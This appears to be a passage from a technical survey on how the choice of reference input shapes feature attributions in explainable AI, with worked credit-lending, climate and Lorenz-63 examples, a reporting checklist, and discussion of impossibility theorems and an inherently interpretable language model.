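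The positive scores are weak evidence because they largely follow from the geometry. The line from the closest point leaves the boundary at a right angle, so every feature that changes does so in the direction that favours the predicted class. In a linear model, each feature's share is proportional to the square of its weight, so no feature can count against the prediction, and every applicant gets the same percentages whatever their income or age. Morasso and colleagues suggest looking at the average gradient and the distance separately to recover the direction of each effect.

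The closest point also depends on the units. If we record the second feature in a unit ten times smaller, its value becomes 10 and its weight becomes 0.1. The scores from the closest boundary point change from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.99, 0.01), although the model's output for every applicant stays the same.

The experiments used only Integrated Gradients and four synthetic datasets, three with two or three features and one of simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels. The search generally found the same boundary as two existing tools, which shows that the search works but not that the resulting attributions are better. In the earlier credit-lending study, attributions still varied between references on the boundary. Models that predict a quantity, such as a temperature, have no decision boundary to search for.

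Cui and Fan look for neutrality in the input instead. They argue that people and models both understand a picture through its pixel values, which count up from zero, so the all-zero picture is the reasonable reference. The model's output for that picture becomes the reference output. But they also show that the object detector DETR draws boxes and assigns class scores for a completely black picture. A picture can therefore look empty to people without being neutral for the model, or the reverse. Their argument also assumes that zero means black, which depends on the preprocessing.

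### Averaging over many references

Any single reference may be unusual, so an explainer can compute attributions from many references and average them. SHAP does this with its background data, and Expected Gradients does it for Integrated Gradients. The averaged attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the references.

Averaging Input×Gradient scores over many references gives the same result as using the average reference, because the derivative in (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ does not depend on the reference x′. For occlusion, averaging amounts to drawing replacement values at random from the data.

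The explainer still has to choose which data to use. In the running example, the lender accepts the training rows (0, −2) and (2, 0) and refuses (2, 1) and (4, 1). The table shows the average scores for the applicant (2, 1).

| References | Input×Gradient | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| All four rows | (0, 1) | (0, 0.75) |
| Accepted rows | (1, 2) | (1, 1.5) |
| Refused rows | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The first feature raises the output, lowers it or makes no difference, depending on the group. Sampling more rows from a group makes its average more precise but does not help decide which group to use.

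Averages can also hide large effects. The occlusion score of 0 for the first feature in the top row is the average of 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the feature has a large effect relative to two of the four rows. Reporting the spread along with the average would show this.

### The reference as part of the question

We can also read the three rows of that table as answers to three different questions. Both features help explain why the applicant's score is higher than that of accepted applicants, but only the first helps explain why it is lower than that of other refused applicants. These answers do not conflict, just as a car can travel at 100 km/h relative to the road and 10 km/h relative to a lorry. Cui and Fan compare a reference to the stationary road against which we measure speed, but this comparison is a better argument for stating the reference than for always using zero.

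*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate example from a 2023 study by Mamalakis and colleagues. A network estimated a year's global mean temperature from a map of that year's temperatures. With a reference of zero, the attribution explained why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and it highlighted broad areas of the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, it explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and it highlighted land and midlatitude oceans. With the map for 2025, it explained why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than 2025, and the scores were small everywhere. A climate scientist would have good reasons to ask any of these questions.

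The climate scientist can choose the question, but when a loan applicant is refused, the lender usually chooses the reference for the explanation. A lender who wants to avoid mentioning the second feature could compare the applicant with other refused applicants, which gives that feature a score of zero. Each score would be correct for that reference but the explanation would still mislead the applicant.

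Ordinary questions also don't specify some settings. "Compared with the average applicant" could mean using a single row of averages as the reference or averaging the scores over all rows as references. Occlusion gives the second feature a score of 1 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

### Does this help methods with a hidden reference?

Higgs and colleagues tested whether different attribution methods measure different things, using the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection and that is now a standard example of chaos. They trained a small ReLU network to predict the system's state a short time ahead. Because the equations are known, they could calculate the exact derivatives, which show how each variable affects the later state. They put these derivatives into the formulas for plain gradients, Input×Gradient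 and Integrated Gradients, which gave each type of method its own benchmark.

The attributions fell into three groups: plain gradients, Input×Gradient with LRP, and Integrated Gradients with Shapley values. Each group agreed best with its own benchmark. Excluding LRP's positive-only rule, the sizes of the scores in the last two groups had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with their own group's benchmark and 0.19 to 0.33 with the other's. The comparison did not include occlusion.

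This supports the view that the methods measure different things, but it does not isolate the effect of the reference. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when they use the same reference. The benchmarks also describe the physical system rather than the network, so a mismatch may mean the network learned the wrong dynamics. Agreement was worst in the stable parts of the system, where the network's forecasts were best.

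For Input×Gradient, we can state the hidden reference by working out what zero means in each column. This makes the question clear, but the answer may still be wrong. In the running example, the question is why the output is 2 rather than 0, but the scores (2, 1) add up to 3 instead of 2.

The same goes for LRP's basic rule, but stating a reference does not help with most other rules, because their reference points differ from unit to unit and do not combine into a single input that could serve as the comparison. The choice of rule also affects the attributions. In the Lorenz-63 network, the correlation between LRP and Input×Gradient was 0.95 with the epsilon rule in every layer, but 0.68 when the positive-only rule replaced it in a single layer.

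Occlusion fits this view best. Each score is exactly how much the output would change if, for example, only this applicant's income were average. The scores need not add up, because each concerns a different altered version of the applicant.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions:

1. the model and the output to explain
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping or processing of the scores for display
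3. the reference input or distribution
4. what it means for a feature to be absent, or how the method alters inputs
5. the path or sampling strategy
6. which mathematical properties the method satisfies
7. the number of samples or steps, random seeds and uncertainty
8. whether attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
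10. known problems that apply to the case

For Input×Gradient, the third item should include the zero point of every column after preprocessing. For occlusion, the second and fourth items should include the group size and the replacement values. LRP's propagation rule is one of the survey's five choices that define an attribution, but no item explicitly covers it, so a study of LRP needs to add it.

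They also recommend that, when two methods disagree, the researcher first check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare their references and definitions of absence, and then measure each method's numerical error. They count a disagreement as real only if it remains after these checks.

A checklist makes the choice of reference visible but does not stop anyone from choosing a convenient one. Fixing the reference before computing any attributions would make a convenient choice harder.

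### What a stated reference still cannot show

People often use attributions to decide what to change. If income has a positive score for predicted default risk, an applicant might conclude that a lower income would reduce the risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many popular methods do not support such conclusions.

The theorem concerns methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means here that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

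Take an input, one of its features and a range of values within a distance δ of the feature's actual value. Then take two ways in which the output could behave over that range, such as rising and falling. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond both ends of the range, and the reference has some probability of lying outside it. A single reference must therefore differ from the input by more than δ in that feature.
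- The possible models include functions that behave in either way within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks can represent such functions if the behaviour within the range is itself piecewise linear.

Under these assumptions, no rule based only on the attribution is guaranteed to distinguish the two behaviours better than random guessing. If a rule recognises rising models with worst-case probability p, it recognises falling ones with worst-case probability at most 1 − p.

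A complete attribution method can give a feature the same score in two models that respond to it in opposite ways near the input. Suppose each model has one feature, the input is 2 and the reference is 0. Model A outputs x/2. Model B outputs 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x above that. Both output 1 at the input and 0 at the reference, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But raising the feature slightly above 2 increases A's output and decreases B's. The score depends on the difference in output between the reference and the input, and a flexible model can have any such difference without behaving differently near the input.

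Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to recourse, where someone wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better decision. They also apply it to detecting spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, by checking whether the output reacts to them. Averaging over references does not help, because the theorem also covers distributions. But the theorem does not undermine the answers to contrastive questions. Models A and B both output 1 more at the input than at the reference, so the score of 1 is correct for that comparison.

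The theorem concerns what someone can infer from the scores of a single attribution method, so it does not prove that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, as Sarpong and Commey claim it does.

Input×Gradient, LRP and occlusion are not complete in general, so the theorem does not cover them directly. But occlusion has the same problem, since it also gives a score of 1 in both models. Input×Gradient gives 1 for model A and −2 for model B, so it distinguishes them. Its score contains the derivative, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The derivative can fail for larger ones. The sign of the score is also misleading for a feature with a negative value, because multiplying by that value reverses the sign of the derivative.

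Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, because a theorem about the worst case might matter little for ordinary models. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and checked what happened when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with zero, which was the mean after standardisation, but both choices were often close to random guessing. The researchers see no way to know the right reference in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

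### Explaining something else

For recourse, one can instead run the model on the changed application. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs will detect whether a feature matters, if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changing any of ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This method needs no reference input, but someone still has to decide which changes to consider.

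Another option is to explain groups of features. The Harsanyi dividends described earlier measure the effect a group has only when all its features are present, a logical AND. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) adds OR interactions, whose effect appears when at least one feature in the group is present. In the earlier example of a review containing both "superb" and "wonderful", the dividends are 1 for each word and −1 for the pair. A single OR interaction of 1 describes the same model more simply.

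This makes explanations shorter but no less dependent on the reference, because Li and Zhang still replace absent features with reference values. If the replacement for both words were "excellent", and the classifier treated that as praise too, the output would be 1 in every case and all interactions would disappear. Combining AND and OR also adds a choice. Each type alone has a unique solution for a given reference, but many mixtures reproduce the outputs equally well. Li and Zhang prefer short explanations, so they choose the mixture whose effects have the smallest total size.

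A more ambitious approach is to train the model on inputs that contain the reference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. During training, masks replace anywhere from none to all of the tokens in each text, and the model learns to predict the hidden tokens. An input token's score is the change in the output when a mask replaces it. This is occlusion with a replacement the model has seen in training, which answers the objection that occlusion tests models on inputs they have never seen. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training.

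The mask gives the model a clear way to represent an unknown word, so masking a word tests how the output changes when the model does not know it. One could instead compare the word with a neutral alternative. Masking can also miss words that are redundant with each other.

Steerling-8B also divides each logit exactly into a remainder and contributions from concepts people can understand, such as sports or politics. Again, the exact sum does not make the contributions unique, because adding the same vector to every token's final-layer weights would change the concept contributions but none of the model's probabilities.

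The paper raises the problem that training can produce many models that perform equally well but work differently, and faithful attributions for two of them may contradict each other. No choice of reference can solve this. Even a faithful explanation is arbitrary in the sense that it depends on which model training happened to produce. Guide Labs responds by using the same concepts, mask and method of adding up contributions for every training run. This makes the explanations of different runs easier to compare, but it does not force the models to rely on the same words or concepts.

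How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If a bank's model refuses an applicant because of their income, a faithful attribution describes the decision the applicant received. It cannot show that income was the deciding factor beyond that model, because an equally accurate model might have refused the same person over their debts.
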